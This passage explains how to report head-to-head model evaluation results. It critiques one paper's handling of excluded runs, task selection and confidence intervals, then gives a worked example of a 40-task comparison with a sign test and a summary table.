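Two choices in the setup could have affected a match this close. Vrdoljak and colleagues excluded and reran any run that hit the limit on steps or output length, which happened 27 times for Opus. They report no such exclusions for GPT-6 Astra. If Opus's excluded runs had counted as zeros, it would have lost roughly 3.6 points, its whole lead, though unfinished runs might have earned partial credit. The engineers also tried out their tasks on an earlier Claude model, so a set chosen for difficulty may be a little harder for Claude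 models than for others.

The paper's conclusion describes the top two models as "statistically tied", but the phrase it uses elsewhere, "not separable", fits the interval better. Opus clearly leads Claude Fable 5.1, with a win–tie–loss record of 82–5–13 and an interval of 54 to 81 points for its net margin.

Lower in the ranking, the conclusion depends on the measure. Gemini 3.8 Flash beat Qwen 3.8 Max by 6.5 points on average, with an interval of 3.0 to 11.0, but its record was 50 wins, 6 ties and 43 losses, which has a p-value of 0.53. The data support the claim that Gemini has a higher average score than Qwen on tasks like these, but not that it wins more of them.

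### Reporting the worked record

Suppose the evaluator of A and B fixed the 40 tasks in advance, collected one output per model and one blind verdict on each task, and tried no other models or settings. The result could then read:

"Model A won 18 of 40 tasks against model B, tied 10 and lost 12. Its net margin was +15 points (95% interval −12 to +40; sign test, mid-p = 0.28), so this comparison does not establish which model is better."

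| Measure | Result for A against B |
|---|---|
| Wins, ties, losses | 18, 10, 12 (45%, 25%, 30%) |
| Net margin, 95% Bonett and Price interval | +15 points (−11.8 to +40.3) |
| Decisive win rate, 95% Wilson interval | 60% (42% to 75%) |
| Sign test on 30 decisive tasks | mid-p = 0.28 |
| Net margin detectable with 80% power | about 38 points |
| Judging | One blind verdict per task, ties allowed |
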